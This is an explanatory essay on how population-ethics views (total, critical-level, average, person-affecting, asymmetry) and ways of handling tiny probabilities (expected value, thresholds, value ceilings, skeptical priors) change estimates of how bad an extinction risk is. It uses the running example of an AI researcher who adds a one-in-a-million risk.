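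Part of its appeal is that adding up well-being satisfies separability, which *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) defines as the principle that in comparing two outcomes one can ignore any group of people who are the same in both. For instance, whether it is good for humanity to continue shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

The total view also implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at a well-being of 100 each, have a total well-being of 1 trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at a well-being of 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion, so on the total view the second population is better. Most people find this very hard to accept.

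It is also hard to avoid, as Parfit showed with an argument that doesn't assume the total view:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Add 10 billion others at 40, without affecting anyone who already exists. Their lives are well worth living, so this doesn't seem to make things worse.
3. Now bring all 20 billion people to 75. The total, the average and the equality all improve, so this seems better.

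The resulting population is twice as large as the first and less happy, but it seems no worse and arguably better. Repeating the steps leads to an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the steps, even though each seems harmless.

The repugnant conclusion is less of a problem for an estimate of extinction risk than it might seem. It concerns trading the quality of lives for the number of people, whereas extinction destroys both. Someone could deny that a huge population with mediocre lives is better than a smaller, happy one and still think that losing ten thousand more centuries of good lives would be very bad, but they would need a theory other than the total view to estimate how bad.

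### A critical level

The economist Charles Blackorby and others have proposed to block the repugnant conclusion by raising the bar. On a *critical-level view*, an extra life improves an outcome only if its well-being exceeds a set level c above zero. A life with well-being w contributes w − c. (The letter w here means average well-being, not the weight that it stood for in the first section.) Measured in lives of average quality,

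M = 8 × 10⁹ + F × (w − c)/w.

The critical level affects only the future term, because the people alive now belong to the population whether or not extinction follows. If the critical level is above 40, Parfit's second step fails, because adding people at a welfare level of 40 makes things worse.

| Critical level, as a share of average well-being | Future term when F = 10¹⁶ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
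| 0 (the total view) | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion lives |
| 50% | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 billion lives |
| 99% | 10¹⁴ | 100 million lives |
| 100% | 0 | 8,000 lives |
| 110% | −10¹⁵ | A gain of 1 billion lives |

A critical level c well below average well-being w barely matters, since the estimate falls by at most half as long as c is no more than half of w. If c is slightly above w, extinction counts as an enormous improvement, even though every missing life would have been worth living. The future term is smaller than the 8 billion present deaths only if c is within about one part in a million of w, and no one can measure either number nearly that precisely.

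The view also implies the notorious *sadistic conclusion*. Let c be 10. Adding one person whose life is torment, at −50, changes the value of the outcome by −60. Adding 100 people with lives worth living, at 9 each, changes it by −100, so on this view it is better to add the tormented person. A low critical level makes such cases milder, but it also brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, with a vast population just above c instead of just above zero. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a high critical level "a double-edged sword" because, as c rises, the vast population looks less repugnant but a growing number of decent lives count as making the world worse.

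### The average view

Others reject adding up altogether and rank outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Let N be the number of people who have lived so far, with average well-being a. If F more people follow, with average w, the overall average changes by

(N × a + F × w)/(N + F) − a = F(w − a)/(N + F).

The increase in the average never exceeds w − a, however large F grows. If the lives of the 120 billion people born so far were on average half as good as future ones, either 10¹⁶ or 10³⁰ more lives would raise the average by almost exactly w/2.

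To get a multiplier from this, we have to ask how many ordinary deaths would lower the average by the same amount. Among N people, the loss of one life's worth of well-being lowers the average by w/N. Dividing by that gives a future term of

N × F(w − a)/[(N + F) × w] ≈ 60 billion lives,

and an expected harm of about 68,000 lives, including the 8,000 deaths among the living. On the same assumptions, the figure could never pass 128,000 even if every earlier life had been worth nothing.

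This limit depends on comparing extinction with deaths in a population that has no future. In a world that will contain 10¹⁶ more people, a single death lowers the average far less, by w/(N + F). Dividing by this smaller amount gives F(w − a)/w, or 5 × 10¹⁵ lives, and the limit disappears. Tarsney and Thomas likewise find that the greatest sacrifice an average utilitarian should ask of the present generation to avoid extinction grows in proportion to F.

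The right figure depends on how the view treats risk. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) argues from general principles that someone who wants the highest average should maximize expected total well-being divided by the expected number of people, rather than the expected average. Applied to the researcher's one in a million, that rule gives the limited figure of 60 billion.

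The limit also rises with the number of earlier lives that count. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the mammals that have lived on Earth amount to more than 10¹³ human lives, even after weighting each by its neurons and lifespan. If N is 10¹³ and those lives had an average value near zero, the researcher's expected harm is about 10 million lives. If the universe also contains so many other civilizations that N is far larger than F, the future term approaches F(w − a)/w, which is the critical-level formula with a as the critical level.

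So an average view limits the stakes only for people who are willing to leave animals and aliens out of the average, and it is awkward for the value of our descendants to depend on that choice. The view also implies that adding a miserable person can improve a world. In an example from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), a world of ten extremely unhappy people gets better on this view when an eleventh unhappy person is added who suffers slightly less than the rest. Participants in the paper's experiments tended to accept this. They also valued greater total welfare, and did so more strongly after a prompt to reflect.

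Kalle Grill, a philosopher who defends a version of the view, starts from the more attractive thought that the exact number of future people doesn't seem important, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. He therefore values a high average quality of life at every future time. If the averages of successive centuries are added together, M depends on how long humanity lasts, not on how many people live in each later century. Ten thousand further centuries at today's quality of life would be worth 8 × 10¹³ present lives even if the population shrank to a few million, because each century's average counts as much as the average for the 8 billion people alive now.

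### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. That excludes people whose births depend on humanity's survival, so the future term is zero whatever F is. M is then 8 billion, and the researcher's expected harm is 8,000.

Everyday practice seems to fit this view. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, quotes the philosopher John Broome on road safety. Saving someone's life on the roads usually leads to many descendants, whose combined well-being is far greater than that person's. If the descendants' well-being counted, governments would have to value road safety much more highly than they do, but nobody includes it.

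Surveys are less clear. Caviola's group found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than neutral. But when Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4.

The *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous, is a serious difficulty for person-affecting views. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, so almost any large policy eventually changes which people exist. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a carbon policy that makes life slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now and much better for the trillions who will live two centuries from now and beyond. But those trillions are different people from the ones who would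 have lived without the policy. The policy hasn't made any of their own lives better, so on a strict person-affecting view it harms the people alive now and benefits no one.

Few people can accept that. It would also distort estimates of catastrophes short of extinction. If a disaster left humanity poor and oppressed for a thousand years, nearly everyone who suffered would exist only because of the disaster, so on a strict view, none of their poverty would count as a loss.

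Thomas describes a "wide" version that avoids this result. It compares the well-being of equal numbers of people in the two outcomes, whether or not they are the same people, and so favors the carbon policy. It gives special treatment only to the *excess* people, the additional people in the larger population. All the lives that extinction prevents are excess lives, so M can stay at 8 billion even on the wide version.

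### Broome's objection to neutrality

Broome spent almost fifteen years arguing against the intuition that extra lives are neutral, although Frick notes that he admits he still feels it strongly. His argument begins with a couple choosing between having no child, having a child with a well-being of 50, and having a child with a well-being of 70, where the choice affects nobody else. If adding a child leaves the world exactly as good as before, then each birth is as good as having no child, so the two births must be equally good. But if the same child could have either life, a well-being of 70 is plainly better than 50.

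"Neutral" therefore can't mean "equally good." A defender might say instead that the worlds with and without the child are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is greedy, because it can cancel harms. If an extra life makes two worlds incomparable, they may stay incomparable even when someone else in the larger world is injured, so the injury doesn't make that world worse than the original.

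Extinction is the extreme case. Suppose that lives with a well-being between 0 and 20 are neutral in this way, and that future lives average 15. We can treat every level in the range as a possible critical level and call one outcome worse than another only if it is worse at all of them. The future term then runs from

F × (15 − 0)/15 = 10¹⁶

down to

F × (15 − 20)/15 ≈ −3.3 × 10¹⁵.

The 8 billion deaths are far too few to make the whole range positive, so extinction is not worse than survival, even though it kills everyone alive. Neutrality was supposed to make those deaths the only thing that counted.

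Frick answers such puzzles by letting the comparison between two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available. Having a child with a welfare level of 50 may be no worse than having no child when those are the only options, but worse when the same child could have had 70. This is a reasonable account of what parents ought to do, but it makes M less stable, because the harm of extinction could change when another option becomes available.

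### When extinction counts as a gain

Few people who think creating happy lives is morally neutral think the same about creating miserable ones. The *procreation asymmetry* is the claim that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone who would foreseeably have a life not worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living.

Plugged directly into the formula, the asymmetry has an alarming result. The good lives in the future term drop out and the bad ones remain. If 1 percent of 10¹⁶ future lives are as bad as the average good life is good,

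M = 8 × 10⁹ − 10¹⁴,

and the researcher's added risk of extinction appears as an expected gain of about 100 million lives. Even one bad life in a million would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that it is hard to interpret neutrality in a way that gives no reasons for preferring an empty future when choosing social policy.

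One way to avoid this result is to weaken the claim. Frick mentions a version on which we have some reason to create happy people, but a much weaker one than our reason not to create miserable people. If a happy life gets a tenth of the weight of an equally miserable one, the good lives in the example, which are 99 percent of the total, count for about 10¹⁵ and easily outweigh the bad ones. But extinction is then an astronomical harm again, so this version doesn't help someone who wants M to stay near 8 billion.

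*Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) defends the full asymmetry by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Frick therefore rejects the idea that we should promote as much well-being as possible. He compares procreation with promising. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to make sure that *if* we create someone, that person's life is worth living. Creating a miserable person goes against this reason. Creating a happy person and creating nobody both comply with it, so it favors neither.

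*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a forum post, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of the world with reasons that concern individuals. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticize his account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find it more plausible than earlier accounts.

The more pressing problem for an extinction estimate is that conditional reasons don't obviously prevent the alarming result. A future of 10¹⁶ people will contain some who are miserable, and each of them goes against the reason Frick describes, whereas an empty future complies with it fully. Frick thinks the asymmetry is compatible with concern for humanity's survival, but that concern has to rest on something other than the happiness of future people.

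Thomas deals with the problem more directly, using a case in which Adam has a good life and can either be the only person or be joined by Eve, Cain and Abel at no cost to him. Eve and Cain would have good lives and Abel's would be slightly bad. If only complaints mattered, we ought not to add the three, because only Abel would have a complaint. Thomas borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that *require* an act and reasons that merely *justify* it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but they can justify doing so despite Abel's complaint.

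He builds this into a theory that compares two options by adding up three things:

- the total well-being of the people who exist in both;
- the well-being of the other people, up to the number that both options have in common;
- the well-being of the excess people, but only if it is negative overall.

The first term is 8 billion, the number of living people extinction would kill. The second is zero because no later people exist after extinction. If the future as a whole would be good, the third is also zero, so M is 8 billion and a minority of miserable lives can't make extinction an improvement. If the future would be bad overall, the third term counts in full and extinction can again be an improvement.

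For a choice between two acts, Thomas handles risk by replacing actual numbers and well-being with expected ones, so the researcher's expected harm is still 8,000. The theory is much harder to apply with three or more options, because under the asymmetry one act can be preferable to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being preferable to the third. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where the same kind of cycle arises.

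The version he describes also rules out creating extra people if this makes those who already exist any worse off. On this "hard" version, people ought not to prevent an extinction risk if preventing it would harm the living more than the risk itself does. A "soft" version would allow them to prevent it for the sake of the people who could then live, but would not require it. An estimate of 8,000 is therefore compatible with quite different views about what people may sacrifice for humanity's survival.

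### Reasons that count no future lives

People who think extinction is bad care about more than the number of lives. Of the reasons Coleman and colleagues offered their American participants, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Neither the loss of progress nor the pain depends on how many people would have lived later.

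Frick gives humanity's survival its own justification. In the last chapter of his 2014 dissertation, he argues from the *final value* of humanity, meaning value that it has for its own sake and not only because of what it does for individuals. We can value a language in a similar way, by wanting it to survive without wanting it to have as many speakers as possible. If that is right, we can add a term H for the loss of humanity itself:

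M = 8 × 10⁹ + H.

The argument doesn't establish how large H is, but Parfit's comparison can be used to estimate it roughly. Someone who counts no future lives but still thinks that going from 80 to 100 percent of people dead makes a greater difference than going from 0 to 80 percent must put H above 4.8 billion present lives. Without a prompt, most people in the experiments didn't think the step from 80 to 100 percent made the greater difference.

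Humanity will presumably die out one day whatever the researcher does, so the added risk mainly affects when. If what matters is that humanity exists at all, an earlier extinction loses little, and H is small. If each further century of human existence has value, H grows with the expected number of centuries, regardless of population size, and so depends again on the disputed level of background risk.

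In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues from the interests of people already alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He also considers a world where nobody can have children any more. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now do, from cancer research to writing novels, because these activities depend on later people to benefit from them or carry them on. On this view, we need successors for our own lives to go well.

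This reason could in principle be quantified. Suppose that knowing there would be no successors removed a share h of the value of each living person's remaining life. Slow extinction through infertility would then do as much harm as the loss of h × 8 billion lives, without killing anyone. Even if h were 1, this would be no worse than killing everybody. Most of this harm does not occur in a sudden catastrophe, because no one is left to live with the knowledge. Scheffler's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that a painless extinction would be bad for the living than to a higher M for a violent one.

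In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also gives a reason to prevent extinction that is based on the past. He draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. About 10,000 generations have passed on what they built and learned, and a generation that let humanity die out would end that partnership. Someone moved by this has a reason to prevent extinction even if they are neutral about creating happy people. But the duty not to end the partnership would be just as strong if only a few more generations were to follow.

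Shulman and Thornley worry that governments can't use arguments like these to decide which measures to fund, because the arguments don't indicate how much a measure must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs. Ord says the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its annual output on existential risks and should raise this at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1 percent. But these targets are judgments about reasonable effort, so no one could use them to calculate how many lives a debt to the past is worth.

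## Whether a tiny probability may be multiplied by an astronomical stake

Even crossing a street carries some risk of a global catastrophe. Häggström gives the example of Sarajevo in 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to World War I. He thinks that whenever he crosses a street, the chance of setting off a catastrophic chain of events is greater than 10⁻³⁰. Suppose it is exactly 10⁻³⁰ and the catastrophe is extinction. If only people alive now count, the expected harm is 8 × 10⁻²¹ deaths, which nobody needs to worry about. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives as the multiplier, it is

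10⁻³⁰ × 10⁵⁸ = 10²⁸ lives.

The AI researcher in the running case still does far more expected harm, at 10⁵² lives. But no ordinary benefit could outweigh the pedestrian's 10²⁸ lives either, so by this estimate the pedestrian acts wrongly too, as does nearly everyone else. Staying at home might also start a catastrophe, so the net harm of going out depends on the difference between the two probabilities. Nobody can say which is larger, and they would have to match to within 10⁻⁵⁸ for the net harm to be less than one life.

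### How expected value leads to fanaticism

Expected-value reasoning sets no lower limit on the probabilities it counts. A chance p of losing V lives is worse than the certain loss of v lives whenever

p × V > v, or V > v/p.

However small p is, a large enough V makes their product exceed any given harm. With M at 10⁵⁸, an added extinction risk of 10⁻⁵⁰ means an expected loss of 100 million lives. It would then be better to let 99 million people die for certain than to accept that risk.

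*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives a version with gains. A donor has $2,000, which could certainly save one person from malaria. It could instead fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favors the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson calls the general principle behind this verdict *fanaticism*: for any probability above zero and any modest benefit, some finite benefit is so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the modest benefit for certain.

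### A chain of reasonable trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

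We can build a similar chain of losses that starts with the certain death of 8,000 people and ends at the running case. Each step multiplies the number of lives lost by ten and cuts the probability by about 23 percent.

| Steps taken | Lives lost if it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | Certain |
| 1 | 80,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 8 × 10¹³ | 8% |
| 27 | 8 × 10³⁰ | 0.1% |
| 54 | 8 × 10⁵⁷ | One in a million |

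The last row nearly matches the researcher's added risk when M is 10⁵⁸. If each step makes things worse, that risk is worse than 8,000 certain deaths, and someone who takes it to spare those 8,000 people has chosen badly.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for comparing risky options must have one of three unwelcome implications. A *reckless* theory implies every step of the chain and therefore that the last option is worse than the first, which makes it nearly the same as a fanatical theory. A *timid* theory rules out one of the steps, because at some point even an unlimited increase in the stakes can't make up for a slight fall in probability. A *non-transitive* theory implies every step but not that the last option is worse than the first. Such a theory would defeat the purpose of an expected-harm estimate, because numerical scores are transitive: if one risk scores higher than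 a second and the second higher than a third, the first scores higher than the third.

Timidity has implausible implications even when no probability is very small. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10,000 lives, except that in one winning case out of a hundred it would be only 999. This is plainly an improvement, and so is the next offer, which saves 100,000 lives but only 998 in the unlucky case. After a thousand such offers, the unlucky case saves nobody and the other winning cases save 10¹⁰⁰³ people. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. A timid theory that rejects this overall trade must also reject one of the offers, although each risks at most one life for an enormous gain.

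Recklessness is a problem if infinite stakes are possible. If any finite benefit is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one, it is also worse than the same tiny chance of an infinite one. If an estimator gives any credence to a future with infinitely many good lives, M is infinite. The researcher and the pedestrian then both have infinite expected harm, so comparing their estimates can't show that adding one in a million to the risk is worse than adding 10⁻³⁰.

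Beckstead and Thomas add a problem that arises even if every possible outcome is finite. A gamble that pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected value, so by that measure it is better than any result it could have. Someone who maximizes expected value would always trade their winnings for another play. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, whether or not the theory uses expected values.

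### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, many participants thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

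He then presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If a large enough gamble at those odds would still beat saving 10 lives for certain, then multiplying the numbers of lives by 100 reverses the ranking, which is strange if every life counts equally. If no gamble at those odds beats any certain benefit, however small, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however vast, beats a trivial benefit at the higher one.

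His most ingenious argument uses *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. If we are extremely uncertain how much value the Indus Valley civilization contained, that uncertainty carries over to the total value of the world, whichever option we choose. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the option with a tiny chance of a vast gain dominates the safe one. Someone who rejects fanaticism would then have to choose the gamble now, while knowing that after enough excavation to settle the facts they would no longer prefer it, whatever the excavation revealed.

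The required uncertainty is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve whose extreme values are unusually likely. For a safe benefit v and a gamble with probability ε, a scale of at least v/ε is enough. With the numbers in the running case, that is

8,000 / 10⁻⁶ = 8 billion lives.

The argument is valid, but the Indus Valley is a poor example. Only so many people can have lived there, so a reasonable distribution doesn't have the endless tails that the argument requires. Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about ancient Egypt, his other example, to avoid the troublesome cases. Uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe is a better example. That uncertainty could easily exceed 8 billion lives, though we can only guess whether its tails are heavy enough.

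### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to set a threshold t and ignore anything less likely:

expected harm = Δp × M if Δp > t, and 0 otherwise.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends treating very small probabilities as zero, a rule he names after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. He argues that maximizing expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but that we live only once, and not long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until we win.

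A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ excludes the pedestrian's risk but leaves the researcher's estimate at 10⁵² lives if M is 10⁵⁸, because it doesn't reduce the stakes of the risks that remain. Ignoring probabilities of one in a million or less would exclude the researcher's risk too, but we would then disregard the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now as well as the future lives.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If extinction could happen in a thousand different ways, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, a threshold of one in a hundred million excludes all of them, although together they make up the researcher's one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the most extreme results up to a fixed *total* probability. But then a benefit with a probability just below the cutoff, however large, can't outweigh a trivial benefit with a probability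 just above it.

A threshold can also make people reverse their own plans. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a virus, which would then have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is one in ten million, so a laboratory that ignores risks below one in a million will spend nothing on protection. If the virus escapes, the risk rises to one in ten thousand, and the laboratory will spend a fortune on the same protection, as it could have foreseen before the experiment began.

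### One researcher or the whole industry

How much a threshold removes depends on whose risk we measure. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers like the one in the running case, working on projects of 50 people each, and that their added risks add up. In the last column, probabilities of one in a million or less count as zero.

| Unit | Added risk | Expected deaths among the living | With the threshold |
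|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's working day | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 32 | 0 |
| One researcher | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | 0 |
| One project | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| The whole industry | about 1% | about 80 million | about 80 million |

If a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is applied to each person separately, it counts no harm from the work of 10,000 people who together have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. This is a strong reason to apply any threshold to the combined risk. The risk from pedestrians crossing the street would still be small enough to ignore. If 8 billion people each crossed ten streets a day for 80 years, at 10⁻³⁰ per crossing, they would add only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the risk of extinction.

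Limits far above one in a million have the same weakness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would accept at most a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying this limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

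*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, defends thresholds against the devil's chain by treating each tiny drop in probability as itself below the threshold. But the drops add up to almost the whole chance of success, so this defense also needs a rule for when to count small probabilities together.

Everyday safety rules need the same kind of grouping. On a single short drive, a seat belt lowers the chance of death by far less than one in a million, but over a lifetime of driving the benefit is substantial. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the usual projects for protecting the far future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at a probability of one in a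 quadrillion.

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still think the far future matters most. This is plausible if they consider combined risks, because on most estimates the total risk of extinction this century is far too high for any sensible threshold to exclude.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Another option is to keep every probability but limit how much any outcome can be worth. Let N be the number of good lives in the universe and B the ceiling. One simple formula is

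value = B × N/(N + B).

When N is small compared with B, the value is close to N. As N grows, the value approaches B but never exceeds it. With a ceiling of 10¹² and, for now, no other lives in the universe, the loss of 8 billion lives counts almost in full, so the researcher's expected harm is about 7,900 lives. The loss of 10⁵⁸ lives counts as 10¹², so the expected harm is 1 million lives for the researcher and 10⁻¹⁸ lives for the pedestrian.

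These numbers are sensible, but there is no reason to choose a ceiling of 10¹² over one of 10¹⁵, which would give a result a thousand times as large. The formula also makes the harm of our deaths depend on how many people exist elsewhere. Suppose that distant galaxies contain 10¹⁵ people with good lives. The value of the universe is then already close to the ceiling, so killing all 8 billion people on Earth lowers it by the equivalent of only about 8,000 lives. The researcher's expected harm falls to 0.008 lives, even though the work can't affect anyone in those galaxies.

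Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling can also distort choices with ordinary odds. Suppose one coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years, so the first toss counts as better.

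They find a ceiling on badness even harder to believe, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less. An estimator could fairly reply that extinction mostly prevents good lives, so limiting the value of good lives would be enough to limit M. But the same problem would remain for tiny chances of vast suffering.

Ordinary risk aversion isn't a milder solution, because it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the worst outcome here is extinction, whose weight we are trying to reduce.

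### Distrusting large estimates

Holden Karnofsky has proposed a different approach, based on the quality of the evidence. A speculative estimate of an enormous effect probably contains an enormous error. We should therefore start from a *prior*, our expectation before seeing the estimate, and move toward the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution,

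adjusted estimate = μ + (X − μ) × σ²/(σ² + s²),

where μ is the prior average, σ the spread of the prior, X the new estimate and s its typical error.

Suppose our prior for M is 8 billion lives with a spread of 10¹¹, and someone estimates M at 10¹⁶. If the typical error is as large as the estimate itself, the formula adds only about a million lives to M, and the researcher's expected harm stays at 8,000 lives. The addition shrinks as the estimate grows, so an estimate of 10⁵⁸ adds practically nothing.

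This is a good response to a stranger who promises a vast reward and gives no evidence. It is less convincing here, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. If the prior has a spread of 10¹¹, Newberry's 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth are about a thousand standard deviations above the average. The prior therefore assigns almost no probability to a million more years of human life, before any evidence about how long species last is considered.

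A fairer prior would spread its probability over powers of ten. Suppose it is centered on 10¹⁰ with a spread of three powers of ten, and the estimate of 10⁵⁸ has a typical error of twelve powers of ten. Applying the formula to the exponents gives 12.8, so the median is about 7 × 10¹². But M is an average, which a few enormous possibilities raise to about 4 × 10²². That is far below 10⁵⁸ and low enough to clear the pedestrian, but the researcher's expected harm is still 4 × 10¹⁶ lives.

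The table compares the results when the original estimate of M is 10⁵⁸.

| Rule | Researcher, Δp = 10⁻⁶ | Pedestrian, Δp = 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 10⁵² lives | 10²⁸ lives |
| Ignore probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁵² lives | 0 |
| Ignore probabilities of one in a million or less | 0 | 0 |
| Value ceiling of 10¹² lives | 1 million lives | 10⁻¹⁸ lives |
| Normal prior for M | 8,000 lives | 8 × 10⁻²¹ lives |
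| Prior over powers of ten | 4 × 10¹⁶ lives | 4 × 10⁻⁸ lives |

### Tarsney's models

Whether we need any of these rules depends on how much of the far future's importance comes from tiny probabilities. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tested this by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Giving it to people in extreme poverty produces about 3,000 quality-adjusted life-years, while spending it on pandemic-risk research slightly raises the chance that humanity survives until the year 3020.

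Tarsney deliberately chose a low figure for that increase. He supposed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labor, so the increase is

p = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The benefit lasts until something makes it irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another civilization might have taken its place if it had died out. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate r per year. His *steady state* model keeps people on Earth, with 6 billion quality-adjusted life-years produced annually for up to 500 million years. His *cubic growth* model lets them settle the stars, and the benefit is

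p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s × t)] × e^(−rt) dt.

Here vₑ is the annual value produced on Earth, and vₛ is the annual value produced around each settled star, which Tarsney sets at 300 million quality-adjusted life-years. Settlers travel at speed s, one tenth the speed of light, and n is the number of stars within the distance they have covered after t years. Because that number grows roughly with the cube of the distance, cutting r to a tenth can raise the benefit about ten thousandfold.

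| Nullifying events per year (r) | Benefit with settlement, relative to cash transfers | Benefit on Earth only, relative to cash transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 0.0004 |
| 0.000001 | 160 million | 0.04 |

With settlement, the pandemic research is the better option if r is below about 0.00018, or one event in 5,500 years. On Earth alone, r has to be below 0.00000004, or one event in 25 million years.

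Tarsney then allowed that his cautious assumptions might be wrong. He gave a 0.1 percent chance to settlement and, if it happens, a 0.1 percent chance to an r of one in a million or less, a 1 percent chance to speeds of at least 80 percent of the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance to huge populations of digital minds. Even these small credences make the research at least 14 billion times as good as the cash transfers. But if these possibilities are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 10⁻¹⁴. The chance that they are all true and that the $1 million makes the difference is 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

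He concludes that the case for the far future is robust for anyone willing to maximize expected value, but that it may depend on several conditions holding together, with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Under more optimistic estimates, where $1 million raises the chance of survival by 10⁻⁷ and each favorable assumption is more likely than not, one could ignore probabilities up to about 10⁻⁸ and still prefer the research.

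The researcher in the running case has a far larger effect than Tarsney's donor. One in a million is 50 million times 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If it is the amount by which the work lowers the chance of surviving until 3020, the Earth-only model gives a substantial loss even when r is 1 percent a year:

10⁻⁶ × 6 × 10⁹ / 0.01 = 600,000 quality-adjusted life-years.

That is 200 times the benefit of the cash transfers, without any space settlement or digital minds.

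### The added risk and the credence in a vast future

Arguments about tiny probabilities often confuse two numbers. One is the contributor's added risk, Δp. The other is the probability that humanity would otherwise have had a vast future, which we can call q. If that future would contain F lives, and we leave out all smaller futures for simplicity,

expected harm = Δp × (8 × 10⁹ + q × F).

Someone can take Δp seriously and still refuse to act on a very small q. If they give a one-in-a-trillion chance to a future with 10⁵⁸ lives, a plain expected-value calculation puts the researcher's expected harm at 10⁴⁰ lives. If they ignore futures with a probability below one in a billion, they drop this future from the calculation and the 8,000 expected deaths remain. They can still count less exotic futures. A 10 percent chance of Newberry's 10¹⁴ lives on Earth would add 10 million lives to the expected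 harm.

Someone might also hold the opposite combination of views, thinking that a vast future is quite likely but refusing to worry about the 10⁻³⁰ risk from crossing a street.

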